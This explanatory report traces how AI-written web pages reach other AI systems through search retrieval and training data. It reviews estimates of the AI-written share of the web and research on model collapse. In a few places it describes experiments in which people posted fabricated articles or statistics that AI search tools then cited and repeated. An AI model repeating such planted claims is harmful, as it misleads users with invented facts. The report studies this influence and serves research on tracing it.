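# How AI systems influence one another through AI-written web content, and whether that influence can be traced

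## How does text written by one AI system reach another?

AI systems write part of what people now publish on the web, including product guides, news summaries, reviews and forum answers. Other AI systems draw on the same web. Some search it while they answer a question, and developers train new models on large collections of its pages. Text from one system can in this way alter the output of another, even if the companies behind the two have never exchanged a message and a year or more lies between the writing and the effect. The supply of AI-written text, meaning text that a language model produced wholly or largely, is not small: Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of the pages in its July 2026 sample, according to Kumari, in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*

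A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Two disclosures required by EU law, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, both put the text in the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of examples that the developer picks for a purpose, such as teaching the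 model to follow instructions.

Much pretraining text comes from crawls, in which a program fetches a web page, stores a copy and moves on to further addresses. Each crawl produces a snapshot of web pages at a given time. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, has collected such snapshots since 2007, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Its August 2026 crawl fetched 2.14 billion pages in two weeks, including 0.7 billion from addresses it had never visited before, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

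Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before a model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the term for models that combine knowledge stored in their weights during training with an external collection of documents. In a current search assistant, a retriever fetches candidate pages, a ranker orders them, and the software adds passages from the best ones to the model's input along with the user's question.

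Training data changes a model's weights, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out, while text retrieved when the model answers does not. If a site owner deletes a false page, a RAG system stops retrieving it once the search index updates. A model trained on the page keeps any effect the page had until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

### From page to answer

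On the retrieval route, a search engine's crawler must first find the page and add it to an index. Google's AI features can show a page only if it is in the search index and eligible to appear in search results with a snippet. When a user asks a question, the model may generate several related searches at once, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds can set off separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The system retrieves pages for all of these searches and writes a response with links to some of them, so a page can contribute to the answer to a question its author never had in mind.

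How quickly new text can reach an AI system through the web depends on how soon it is indexed. Search Engine Land's *It can take hours to weeks for new content to be indexed* reports that John Mueller of Google gave a range of several hours to several weeks. It adds that Google can index news sites within minutes but does not guarantee to index anything. Google says a recrawl requested by a site owner can take a few days to a few weeks. Tests on live products fit the faster end of these ranges. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that AI systems repeated a journalist's fabricated blog post within 24 hours. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, researchers at Fudan University used ChatGPT to draft articles about an invented concept, revised them by hand and posted them.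 Eight of ten AI search tools cited the articles within seven days. However, when the same team posted about a fictional keyboard, none of the four tools that search the English-language web cited those posts in the week. The two cases differed in subject, amount of competing material and type of question, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

### From page to weights

The training route is slower and has more stages. Few developers describe it in full, but one account appears in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its open family of models. The team started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots with a cutoff of 31 December 2024. It extracted the plain text from the pages and then began to cut down the pool of 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed pages with a lot of internal repetition or common spam phrases. The team then deleted exact copies by comparing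 hashes, which are short codes computed from a document's text. Finally, it looked for near-copies with MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap, and kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster.

That last rule can make it harder to find where a text originated. If a site copies an article with small changes and the crawler visits the copy last, deduplication keeps the copy in the training data and removes the original. A thorough rewrite may share so few word sequences with its source that MinHash does not group the two, and then both stay in the data.

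About a year passed between the Olmo 3 cutoff and the paper. The researchers' handbook *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls the date on which data collection stopped the knowledge cutoff, but many pages may have been collected long before that date. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on pages that its own crawler gathered from about 2018 to December 2025, along with text from Common Crawl, and put the model on the EU market on 23 April 2026. The delay between crawl and release therefore ranged from about four months to about eight years. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026 and a market date of 23 July 2026, so some pages may have been crawled only weeks before release. Anthropic's summary does not break the crawl down by training stage, so pages from the final weeks may not have been used in pretraining.

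A single crawl can also supply pages for both retrieval and training. OpenAI runs one crawler for ChatGPT's search results (OAI-SearchBot) and another for training data (GPTBot). A separate agent, ChatGPT-User, visits pages when needed to answer a user's question. A site owner can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler, but if the owner allows both, OpenAI may use the results of one crawl for both search and training.

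### People, and sources that a developer chooses

AI-written text also travels through people. Someone asks a chatbot a question, takes a figure from the answer and puts it into a report or a forum post in their own words. In a test by the search researcher Metehan Yesilyurt, invented statistics from a site he had filled with AI-written pages turned up in a bank's research note and an academic article (Yesilyurt, 2026, *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable*). *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, by his analysis, they got there mainly through ChatGPT. A person can repeat a number the same afternoon or three years later. A tool that looks for AI-written prose would correctly pass the new text because a person wrote it, even though the claim inside came from a machine.

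In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model on the outputs of another, and so knows which model the text came from. More broadly, developers make or buy synthetic data, which is model-generated text for training. OpenAI names GPT-5.4 as one of the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5. AI-written pages collected by a crawler enter the same training run, but without the name of the model that wrote them. Hohensinner and colleagues write that training on other models' text lets the uncertainty about unknown sources grow "to a second layer", meaning that the developer of the new model does not know which model wrote a page, and could not look up that model's sources if it did.

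### An invented battery life

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the routes by which text from one AI system reaches another. In March, the editor of a shopping site asks system A for a guide to wireless headphones. A writes that one pair's battery lasts 47 hours. Nobody has measured the battery life; A generated the number because it was a plausible way to continue the sentence. The editor publishes the guide. The company that runs A can log the prompt, output, account and time, and the site's publishing software stores the text and posting date. The public sees only the page, which may show a date and the editor's byline.

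In April the owners of two other sites paste the guide into system B and ask for a fresh version, and both new versions keep the 47 hours. The company that runs B can log the old text next to each new one, so only that company can have a direct record of the link between the pages. It has no record that the old text came from A, because the pasted text isn't labeled as A's. The first site's server log shows two more visits among thousands.

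In May a shopper asks system C which headphones last longest on a flight. C retrieves all three pages and answers "47 hours", with three links. The company that runs C can log the question, the searches and the pages, but the shopper sees only three sources that give the same figure. Kumari describes nearly the same sequence for a gadget review, which AI summarises and other sites rework into a buying guide. She points out that the apparent agreement may go back to one origin. Her example starts with a hands-on test. Ray (2026), in *The AI Slop Loop*, offers a working theory that a chain with no such first-hand source produced the citations for a Google ranking update that never took place.

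A crawler collects the three pages in June. The crawl archive stores their content and an index entry for each. For Common Crawl, the useful index columns that Hugging Face lists are the address, host, language, file type, fetch status, fetch time and the copy's position in the archive. None of these columns identifies the author or model that wrote a page.

The next year a developer trains model D on that crawl. The three guides contain no spam phrases and are no more repetitive than other guides, and B has reworded two of them enough to escape deduplication, so D's training data contains the figure three times. The developer may have an internal list of the training files, but it publishes far less detail. The summaries for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 name the crawler, the period and broad kinds of site, such as technical documentation or government resources, but don't list pages. D may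 now answer "47 hours" when asked about the headphones, without searching or giving a link. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that model parameters do not link back to the training data by default, so D's weights contain no pointer to the guides.

The shopper from May could also post in a forum that the headphones "easily do two days". The crawler would collect that post too, and it would count as human testimony.

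### What a direct call would have left behind

Suppose instead that C had obtained the figure by calling A through the programming interface that A's operator sells to other companies. C's software would have sent a request with an account credential and the model's name, and the reply would have come back over the same connection a few seconds later. Both companies could log the exchange. Either log would identify the request, its time and both parties, and an investigator could check it against the other log.

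When A wrote the guide, nobody could have logged C or D as its recipient, because C had not yet received its question and D did not exist. When C fetched the guide, the request went to the shopping site's server, which had no part in writing it and sends out human-written pages in the same way. The format of a web page does not require the publisher to declare which software wrote the text. There is somewhat more evidence of who reads a page. A large company's crawler normally gives its name in a part of the request called the user-agent string, and OpenAI publishes the internet addresses its crawlers use, so a site owner can check that the visitor is genuine. But the owner cannot tell from a log of the visit how the page was used. If one crawl may serve both search and training, the page could have been used for either, or it could have been filtered out.

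Records exist on both sides, but A's operator, three site owners, B's operator, the crawl archive and D's developer each hold only some of them. Most of these parties have never heard of one another, and their entries share no identifier that could link them. Matching the records is also harder than for a call, which has one sender and one recipient, because any number of systems can fetch a page and a model trains on billions of pages.

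### The tracing problem

Tracing the 47 hours from D back to A requires answering three separate questions. The first is which model wrote a page, judging from the text alone. The second is which text shaped a model's output, which for C means the pages in its input and for D means some documents among the billions its developer used in training. The third is how the text got from page to model, including who copied or rewrote it, when a crawler collected it, and which version passed the filters.

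*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the field in a related way. It separates tracing an output to a particular model, to that model's internal mechanisms, to its training samples and to external documents. The training samples and external documents correspond to the cases of D and C. All four kinds of tracing work back from an output to what produced it, and none covers how a text moves from site to site before a model takes it in.

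Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Suppose an investigator proves that A wrote the March guide and that D answers "47 hours". D may still have got the figure from one of B's rewrites, from a person who had read C's answer, or from none of these. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 come from rival companies, but both were trained on text from Common Crawl. If the training data of A and D overlaps in a similar way, the same number could be a likely guess for both, without either influencing the other. To rule that out, the investigator would have to know what D would have answered if the guide had never gone online.

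## How much of what AI systems read was written by AI?

Published estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from 7 per cent to 74 per cent, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some sampled pages of any age, others sampled only new pages, and several included text that a person wrote and AI then edited. All the estimates depend on detectors, which are programs that use a text's wording to predict whether AI wrote it, and detectors make mistakes.

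### Five counts of the web

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the broadest sample, with 10,000 English-language pages picked at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with the Internet Archive, a non-profit that keeps dated copies of web pages, and sampled only pages that the Archive had first saved in a given month. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted sites instead of pages, and treated a site as AI-written if a language model wrote most or all of its informational prose.

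Companies with products or services to sell made the other two counts. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers articles and listicles. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) describes a count by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software and was about to add the detector used in the count to its product.

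| Count | English-language sample | What counted as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 pages of any age and kind, crawled January 2021 to July 2026 | A score of 0.2 or more on Open Pangram, where 0 is human and 1 is AI; includes AI-edited pages | 10% in July 2026; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New pages, one per host, August 2022 to May 2025; longest paragraph only, at least 100 words | "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" on Pangram v3 | About 35% by mid-2025 |
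| Graphite | 55,400 articles and listicles dated January 2020 to March 2026 | Primarily AI, averaged over Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Law | 900,000 new pages, one per domain, April 2025 | Any AI text, on Ahrefs' own detector | 74.2%; 2.5% AI throughout |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 sites in Common Crawl, January 2020 to July 2026, 15 pages from each | Site mostly AI-written, on the open detector Binoculars | 7.3% of all sites; 20.9% of those first archived in early 2026 |

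### Why the results differ

Pages stay online for years, so AI-written pages make up a smaller share of the whole web than of its recent additions. The 10 per cent and 35 per cent figures that Bestvater and colleagues report are consistent if a little over a quarter of the pages in the July 2026 sample appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suppose 2,650 of the 10,000 pages are newer than ChatGPT. If the detector flags 35 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 7,350 older pages, it flags about 930 newer pages and 70 older ones, for a total of 1,000, or 10 per cent of the sample.

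The calculation assumes that nobody has rewritten the older pages with AI, and that newer pages without a date are as likely to contain AI text as newer pages with one. The second assumption is doubtful. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10 to 15 per cent of pages, so the 35 per cent figure is based on at most 1,500 pages, which are not a random subset. Dates are probably more common on news stories and blog posts than on shop pages or forums. If the detector flagged only 20 per cent of all newer pages, those pages would have to make up 47 per cent of the sample to produce the same total.

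The age of the pages counted also explains why one measure keeps rising while another has levelled off. Graphite found that AI accounted for 35.9 per cent of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years, and the share has stayed close to half since early 2025. Bestvater and colleagues measured .com pages of any age and found that the AI share rose from 5.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 9.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. A constant AI share of about half of new articles is enough to cause this rise, because each month adds AI-written pages to an existing stock written almost entirely by people.

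The estimates also depend on the kind of page sampled. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* points out that Graphite kept only articles, while the Pew sample includes forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI. Differences between domains support this explanation. In 2026 Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 9.4 per cent of .com pages, 4.6 per cent of .org pages and about 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages.

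Law's 74 per cent is so high because it includes every page on which the Ahrefs detector found some AI text. He also breaks down the mixed pages by how much of their text was AI, but it is unclear whether his percentages are shares of the mixed pages or of the whole sample. If they are shares of the mixed pages, 28 per cent of all new pages were at least 41 per cent AI; if they are shares of the whole sample, 39 per cent were. Both figures are much closer than 74 per cent to the 35 per cent in the other two counts of new pages. Law gives no error rates for the detector.

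A count of sites gives a site with 15 pages the same weight as one with thousands. He and Govindan found 18 AI-written sites, on subjects such as recipes and home life, that shared one advertising account and together held more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one fictitious author. These sites add only 18 to a count of sites, but a crawler that collected them in full would add more than 290,000 pages to its archive.

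### What detector errors do to the counts

Open Pangram flagged 1.0 to 1.1 per cent of .com pages from 2021 and 2022 as AI-written, although people can't have published much AI-written text before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center attributes this to false positives, or human-written pages wrongly flagged as AI-written. Pew also ran 62,370 pages from seven crawls through Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged almost none of the pages from the early crawls.

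If the error rate is still 1 per cent, about 90 of the 1,000 flagged pages in the July 2026 sample are human-written, which would lower the estimate from 10 per cent to 9. A constant error rate can't explain why the share on .com pages has grown almost ninefold, but it matters a great deal where AI text is rare. The 2026 figure for .gov, 0.76 per cent, comes from five flagged pages out of 669. For .edu, the detector flagged 1.03 per cent of pages in 2026 and between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent before ChatGPT, so perhaps half of the 2026 flags are wrong.

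False positives hardly affect Graphite's figure of 50 per cent. Its three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's release. They caught at least 95 per cent of the test articles that Graphite generated with each of three recent models. However, Graphite did not test the detectors on articles that AI drafted and a person then rewrote.

Detectors can also miss AI text, and their accuracy can fall quickly when new models appear. He and Govindan's method missed only about 2 per cent of the AI-written sites in their original tests, but it recognised none of the 67 sites they generated in September 2026 with the newest version of a commercial site builder. It also missed the sites they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They therefore call their results lower bounds. The share of new sites that the method identified as AI-written peaked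 at 25 per cent in the first half of 2025 and then dipped, and they suspect this was because site owners had moved to newer models.

Pangram's commercial detector did recognise all 67 sites. But three of the five counts rely on some version of Pangram, so the match between Bestvater and colleagues and Dolezal and colleagues at 35 per cent is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both results would share any blind spot Pangram has. Pangram also gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant, though they say they applied only after comparing four detectors and choosing Pangram's. Using a different detector and a stricter definition, He and Govindan still found that AI had written most of the prose on a fifth to a quarter of recent sites. I think this is the best independent evidence that the share among new pages is large.

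The verdict on a single page is still unreliable. Pangram's open and commercial detectors agreed on 96 per cent of pages in the Pew comparison, but most pages are plainly human-written and easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.61.

### What search systems retrieve and cite

Search engines select which pages to return, so the share of AI-written text that a retrieval-augmented system retrieves may differ from the share on the web. He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing between February and August 2025 and could classify 18,169 of the sites in the top 20 results. AI had written most of the prose on 13.6 per cent of them. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44 per cent of the queries. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 compared with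 11.

Older sites could also be AI-written. Two thirds of the AI-written sites in the Bing results had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had switched to AI-written text, and others had been inactive until somebody reused the address. CGS.org once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

*Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, June 2026), a vendor's study, covers about 150,000 pages from Google's top ten results that were long enough for the Ahrefs detector. Pages with at least 80 per cent AI text made up 8.4 per cent of those in first position and 11.7 per cent of those in tenth. In a separate sample, Google had indexed 49 per cent of the pages with little AI text and 40 per cent of those with the most. Google's selection therefore seems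 to reduce AI text somewhat without keeping it out. Law thinks Google is reacting to poor quality and not to AI as such, but his data can't settle this.

The sources an AI assistant cites are closer to what it reads, although they leave out pages it retrieved but did not link to. The highest figures come from *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), which used ChatGPT's references as starting material for simulations of repeated retrieval. GPTZero classed 38.9 per cent of the references from January 2026 as AI-written and 42.7 per cent of those from early June.

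These percentages depend heavily on the questions. Of the 1,002 questions that Druck and Smith put to ChatGPT, 843 called for a comparison of named things, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" They note that marketers target this type of question, so many of the available pages may exist to be cited. For the more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the AI-written share was 20.6 per cent in January and 27.5 per cent in June. Weighting both types equally would give overall figures of about 31 and 37 per cent. Druck and Smith also counted as AI-written any references that GPTZero labelled "Mixed". In Graphite's sample of articles, that label applied to 6.4 per cent, so the choice probably adds a few points but doesn't account for most of the result.

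Druck is Graphite's chief AI officer and Smith is its chief executive, and the agency has a commercial interest in how pages perform in AI answers. Graphite has also published much lower numbers. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports that Graphite found in 2025 that AI had generated 18 per cent of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity and 14 per cent of those that ranked in Google. Graphite's 2026 study of new articles still cites separate research for the claim that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. A change in the questions or a real increase could explain why the figures differ, but Druck and Smith don't reconcile them and leave the subject to a later paper.

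In an academic audit, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram. It classed about 16 per cent of the unique sources as AI-generated, which is nearer the low end of the range and close to the January result for general questions in *RAG Collapse*. The share was highest for environmental questions. I would therefore use 40 per cent only for questions about what to buy or where to go, and roughly 15 to 25 per cent for general knowledge questions.

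### What enters training data

Training also draws on older pages, which lowers the AI-written share. The Olmo 3 team used Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024, many of them from before ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 4.7 per cent of .com pages in the second half of 2024, a figure that includes AI-edited pages and false positives. AI-written pages therefore probably made up no more than about 5 per cent of the English pages in the Olmo 3 snapshots before filtering. The share would be roughly twice as high for a developer starting from 2026 crawls.

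Filtering can raise or lower the share of AI-written text. Developers discard pages with little continuous prose, most of which are probably human-written lists, menus and product pages. He and Govindan applied such a filter before they looked for AI text. It came from Dolma, an open collection of training data, and removed repetitive pages and pages with too few common English words, among others. Their 7.3 per cent is therefore a share of sites that had at least 15 pages left after filtering. AI-written text usually reads like ordinary prose, which is what the filter checks for.

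Filters remove a larger share of cruder machine text. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the filters of the open corpus FineWeb keep only 3.0 per cent of archived pages from Nepenthes, a tool that generates mazes of nonsense for crawlers, though one such page appeared in the released corpus. Nepenthes chains words together using simple statistics, so this rate can't be applied to fluent articles written by a language model.

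A developer could run a good detector over its whole crawl, but it would be expensive. He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites, or 1.5 million pages, would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram's commercial detector and about $300 with Binoculars, which misses text from the newest models. At Pangram's price, checking a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, the size of Common Crawl's in August 2026, would cost around $30 million, even if only a fifth of the pages had enough prose to test. A large developer could build a cheaper detector of its own.

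AI-written pages also differ from human-written ones in ways that may matter for training. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were. They found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of factual errors identified by human fact-checkers, but with only 33 months of data, they could easily have missed a small effect.

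Automatic translation put machine-generated text on the web before chatbots did. Research cited by He and Govindan shows that much of the web in languages with relatively little online text is machine-translated. The five counts above cover only English, so they can't show how much machine text a multilingual model learns from.

For closed models, the AI-written share of the training data is unknown. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to measure AI-written text in a corpus before training, treats any large crawl as contaminated to an unknown degree. OpenAI and Anthropic don't list the pages they train on, so no outsider can run a detector over them. Counts of AI-written web pages are a poor substitute, because a developer may remove AI-written pages, repeat favoured sources several times or add synthetic data. Models also learn from tokens, so a long page has more weight than a short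 one.

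## When does training on AI-written text make models worse?

In experiments, models get worse when they train mostly on unchecked output from earlier models and the data no longer includes the original human text. They deteriorate much less if the human text stays in, and carefully selected AI-written text can even improve a model. Researchers call this deterioration model collapse, but they use the term for several effects, which explains much of the disagreement about how serious it is. All of these effects involve retraining, but a search assistant's answers can also converge through retrieval, without any change to its weights.

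### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one headphone review in 1,000 warns that the pair hurts people who wear glasses. A model that has learned perfectly from these reviews gives the warning at the same rate. If it writes 500 new reviews, there is a 61 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 500) that none of them contains the warning. If none does, a second model trained only on those 500 reviews can't learn about the problem, and neither can any later model in the chain. Remarks about sound quality survive because many of the reviews contain them.

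In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) treat statistical approximation error as the primary cause of collapse. This error arises because samples are finite, so even a model that fits its data perfectly suffers from it. They show that if such a model keeps training on its own samples, eventually only one outcome is left. The chance that an outcome is the one that survives equals its probability in the original data.

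They also describe errors that come from the model itself, which may be too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks gives a high probability to the gap between them, where there was little data. The training procedure can also cause errors, even with a flexible model and unlimited data. These errors can add false material as well as remove true material, and the next model learns the false material as if it were real.

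The settings used to generate the text matter too. A low temperature makes a model choose likely tokens more often. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that this removes rare cases from the text before anyone trains on it.

### A bell curve that narrows

We can calculate the loss exactly for a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Suppose we draw n numbers from a Gaussian and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. We then draw n numbers from the new curve, fit again, and repeat.

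The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. The sample's mean lies in the middle of the sample, so these distances are on average slightly smaller than the distances from the true mean. Each fit therefore multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/n), and after g generations:

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^g × original variance

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99 per cent of the expected variance, so about 37 per cent (0.99^100) remains after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, 99 per cent remains after 100 generations. The loss is slow when the number of data points in each generation is much larger than the number of generations.

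A standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, stops the expected variance from shrinking. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. Factors of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but a chain multiplied by both keeps only 0.75 of its original variance. With n = 100, a typical chain keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 generations, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average at 100 per cent.

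Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthens the earlier proofs for Gaussians and linear regression. He shows that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough from one generation to the next or the old data stays in use.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

The language-model experiment that made model collapse widely known was small. Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block. The predictions formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next generation.

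The researchers measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on none of the original data. The paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28, although the second reading doesn't match the starting value of 34. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined a graph in the 2023 preprint and found that perplexity rose, fell again and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. A rise from 20 to 28 fits this range, at 40 per cent, but a rise of 20 to 28 points from 34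 would be 59 to 82 per cent. On either reading, the later models still predicted the text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

The generated text did deteriorate. A ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Part of the damage may have come from Shumailov and colleagues' use of beam search to generate the data. Beam search keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step, so it would have left out rare wording from the beginning. Each generation also started from a pretrained model, so the experiment does not show what happens when AI-written text enters pretraining.

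In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that each generation's data replaces the data before it. On the web, new pages are usually added to the old ones. They compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models generated.

They pretrained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Error on test stories rose with each generation when new AI-written text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to it. This held for every model size and both sampling temperatures they tried, though error under replacement rose faster at the lower temperature. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated TinyStories, so even the "real" data was AI-written.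 The experiment therefore shows that keeping the original data preserves what was in it, but it doesn't show how well the result carries over to human writing, which is much more varied.

Accumulation worked less well for image models trained on photographs of faces. Their error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

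### Why accumulation limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from n real examples that contain random noise with variance σ². The next model learns from n new examples labeled by the first, with fresh noise added. Error is the expected squared gap between a model's predictions and the true relationship.

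If each dataset replaces the last, the error of model number g in the chain is:

E(replace) = σ²d / (n − d − 1) × g

If the datasets accumulate, it is:

E(accumulate) = σ²d / (n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/g²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many models there are. The formulas assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. The replacement formula comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues.

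With 10 inputs and 111 examples per generation, the first model has an error of 0.1σ². Under replacement, the error grows to σ² by the tenth model and 10σ² by the hundredth. Under accumulation, it is 0.155σ² at the tenth model and never exceeds 0.165σ². The error levels off under accumulation because each new dataset is a smaller share of the total. The tenth dataset, for example, is a tenth of the data when it is added, so its noise shifts the fitted weights a tenth as much as it would under replacement. Since the error depends on the square of that shift, the tenth dataset adds a hundredth as much error.

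Both the original data and the amount of data matter. If each generation trains on a purely synthetic dataset that grows as fast as the accumulated one, error rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generations. This is slower than with ordinary replacement, but the error still rises without limit.

Synthetic data can still do harm when the error has a limit. In this example, it raises the error by up to 64 per cent compared with a model trained on the first 111 real examples alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point about accumulation, citing earlier work in which the final model performed worse than one trained purely on real data. If all ten datasets had been real, the error would have fallen to about 0.01σ², roughly a fifteenth of the tenth model's error with accumulation.

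The web resembles accumulation more than replacement, though not exactly. People keep writing new pages, which makes the web safer than this experiment, where no human data is added after the first generation. But old pages go offline, and deduplication can keep a lightly edited AI version of a page and drop the human original.

### How much harm a small share can do

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this reassuring result. It proves that, in linear regression, mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to the abstract, even a 1 per cent synthetic share can cause collapse.

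What they mean by collapse is that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model. When a model trains on real data only, its error approaches zero as the dataset grows. With a fixed share p of synthetic data, the error approaches a floor of about:

p² × D

where D measures how far the relationship in the synthetic data departs from the real one. A model trained entirely on synthetic data has a floor of D. At a 50 per cent share the floor is a quarter of D, at 10 per cent a hundredth, and at 1 per cent a ten-thousandth. The 1 per cent example is therefore much less alarming than the word collapse suggests, because the extra data stops helping only once the error is already very small.

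The two papers' findings can both be true of the same model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error does not grow without limit if the original data stays in the training mix, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that it does not fall to zero as long as a constant share of the data is wrong in the same way.

The size of D matters as much as the share. If newer models write more like humans, D falls, and so does the floor. The proof also covers any other training data whose distribution differs from the real one, so a large set of careless human-written product pages could have the same effect.

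"Strong Model Collapse" predicts that larger models generally suffer more when the synthetic data differs a lot from the real data. Once models have more adjustable parameters than training examples, larger ones may suffer less, although the harm doesn't disappear. The paper tests these predictions on GPT-2 models, using stories generated by another language model, Mixtral.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a simple statistical model of language. In that model, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, but the outcome of training on a mix of real and synthetic data depends on how much synthetic data the developer adds.

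### Eight definitions of collapse

By 2025, researchers were using the term "model collapse" for results that measured different things. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject, some explicit and others implied by the results. In the table, "error" means average error on real data.

| What researchers look at | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Large loss of performance | Error rises quickly and severely, often with no stated threshold |
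| Any loss of performance | Error is higher than with real data alone |
| Long-term error | Error grows without limit over the generations |
| Variety | The variance of the output approaches zero |
| Value of more data | Error no longer falls with dataset size as it does with real data |
| Main groups in the data | A whole group disappears or blends into another |
| Rare cases | The model can no longer represent unusual examples |
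| Invented material | The model produces things that the real data would not contain |

A result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture that included its own output. A standard measure of error had doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had levelled off.

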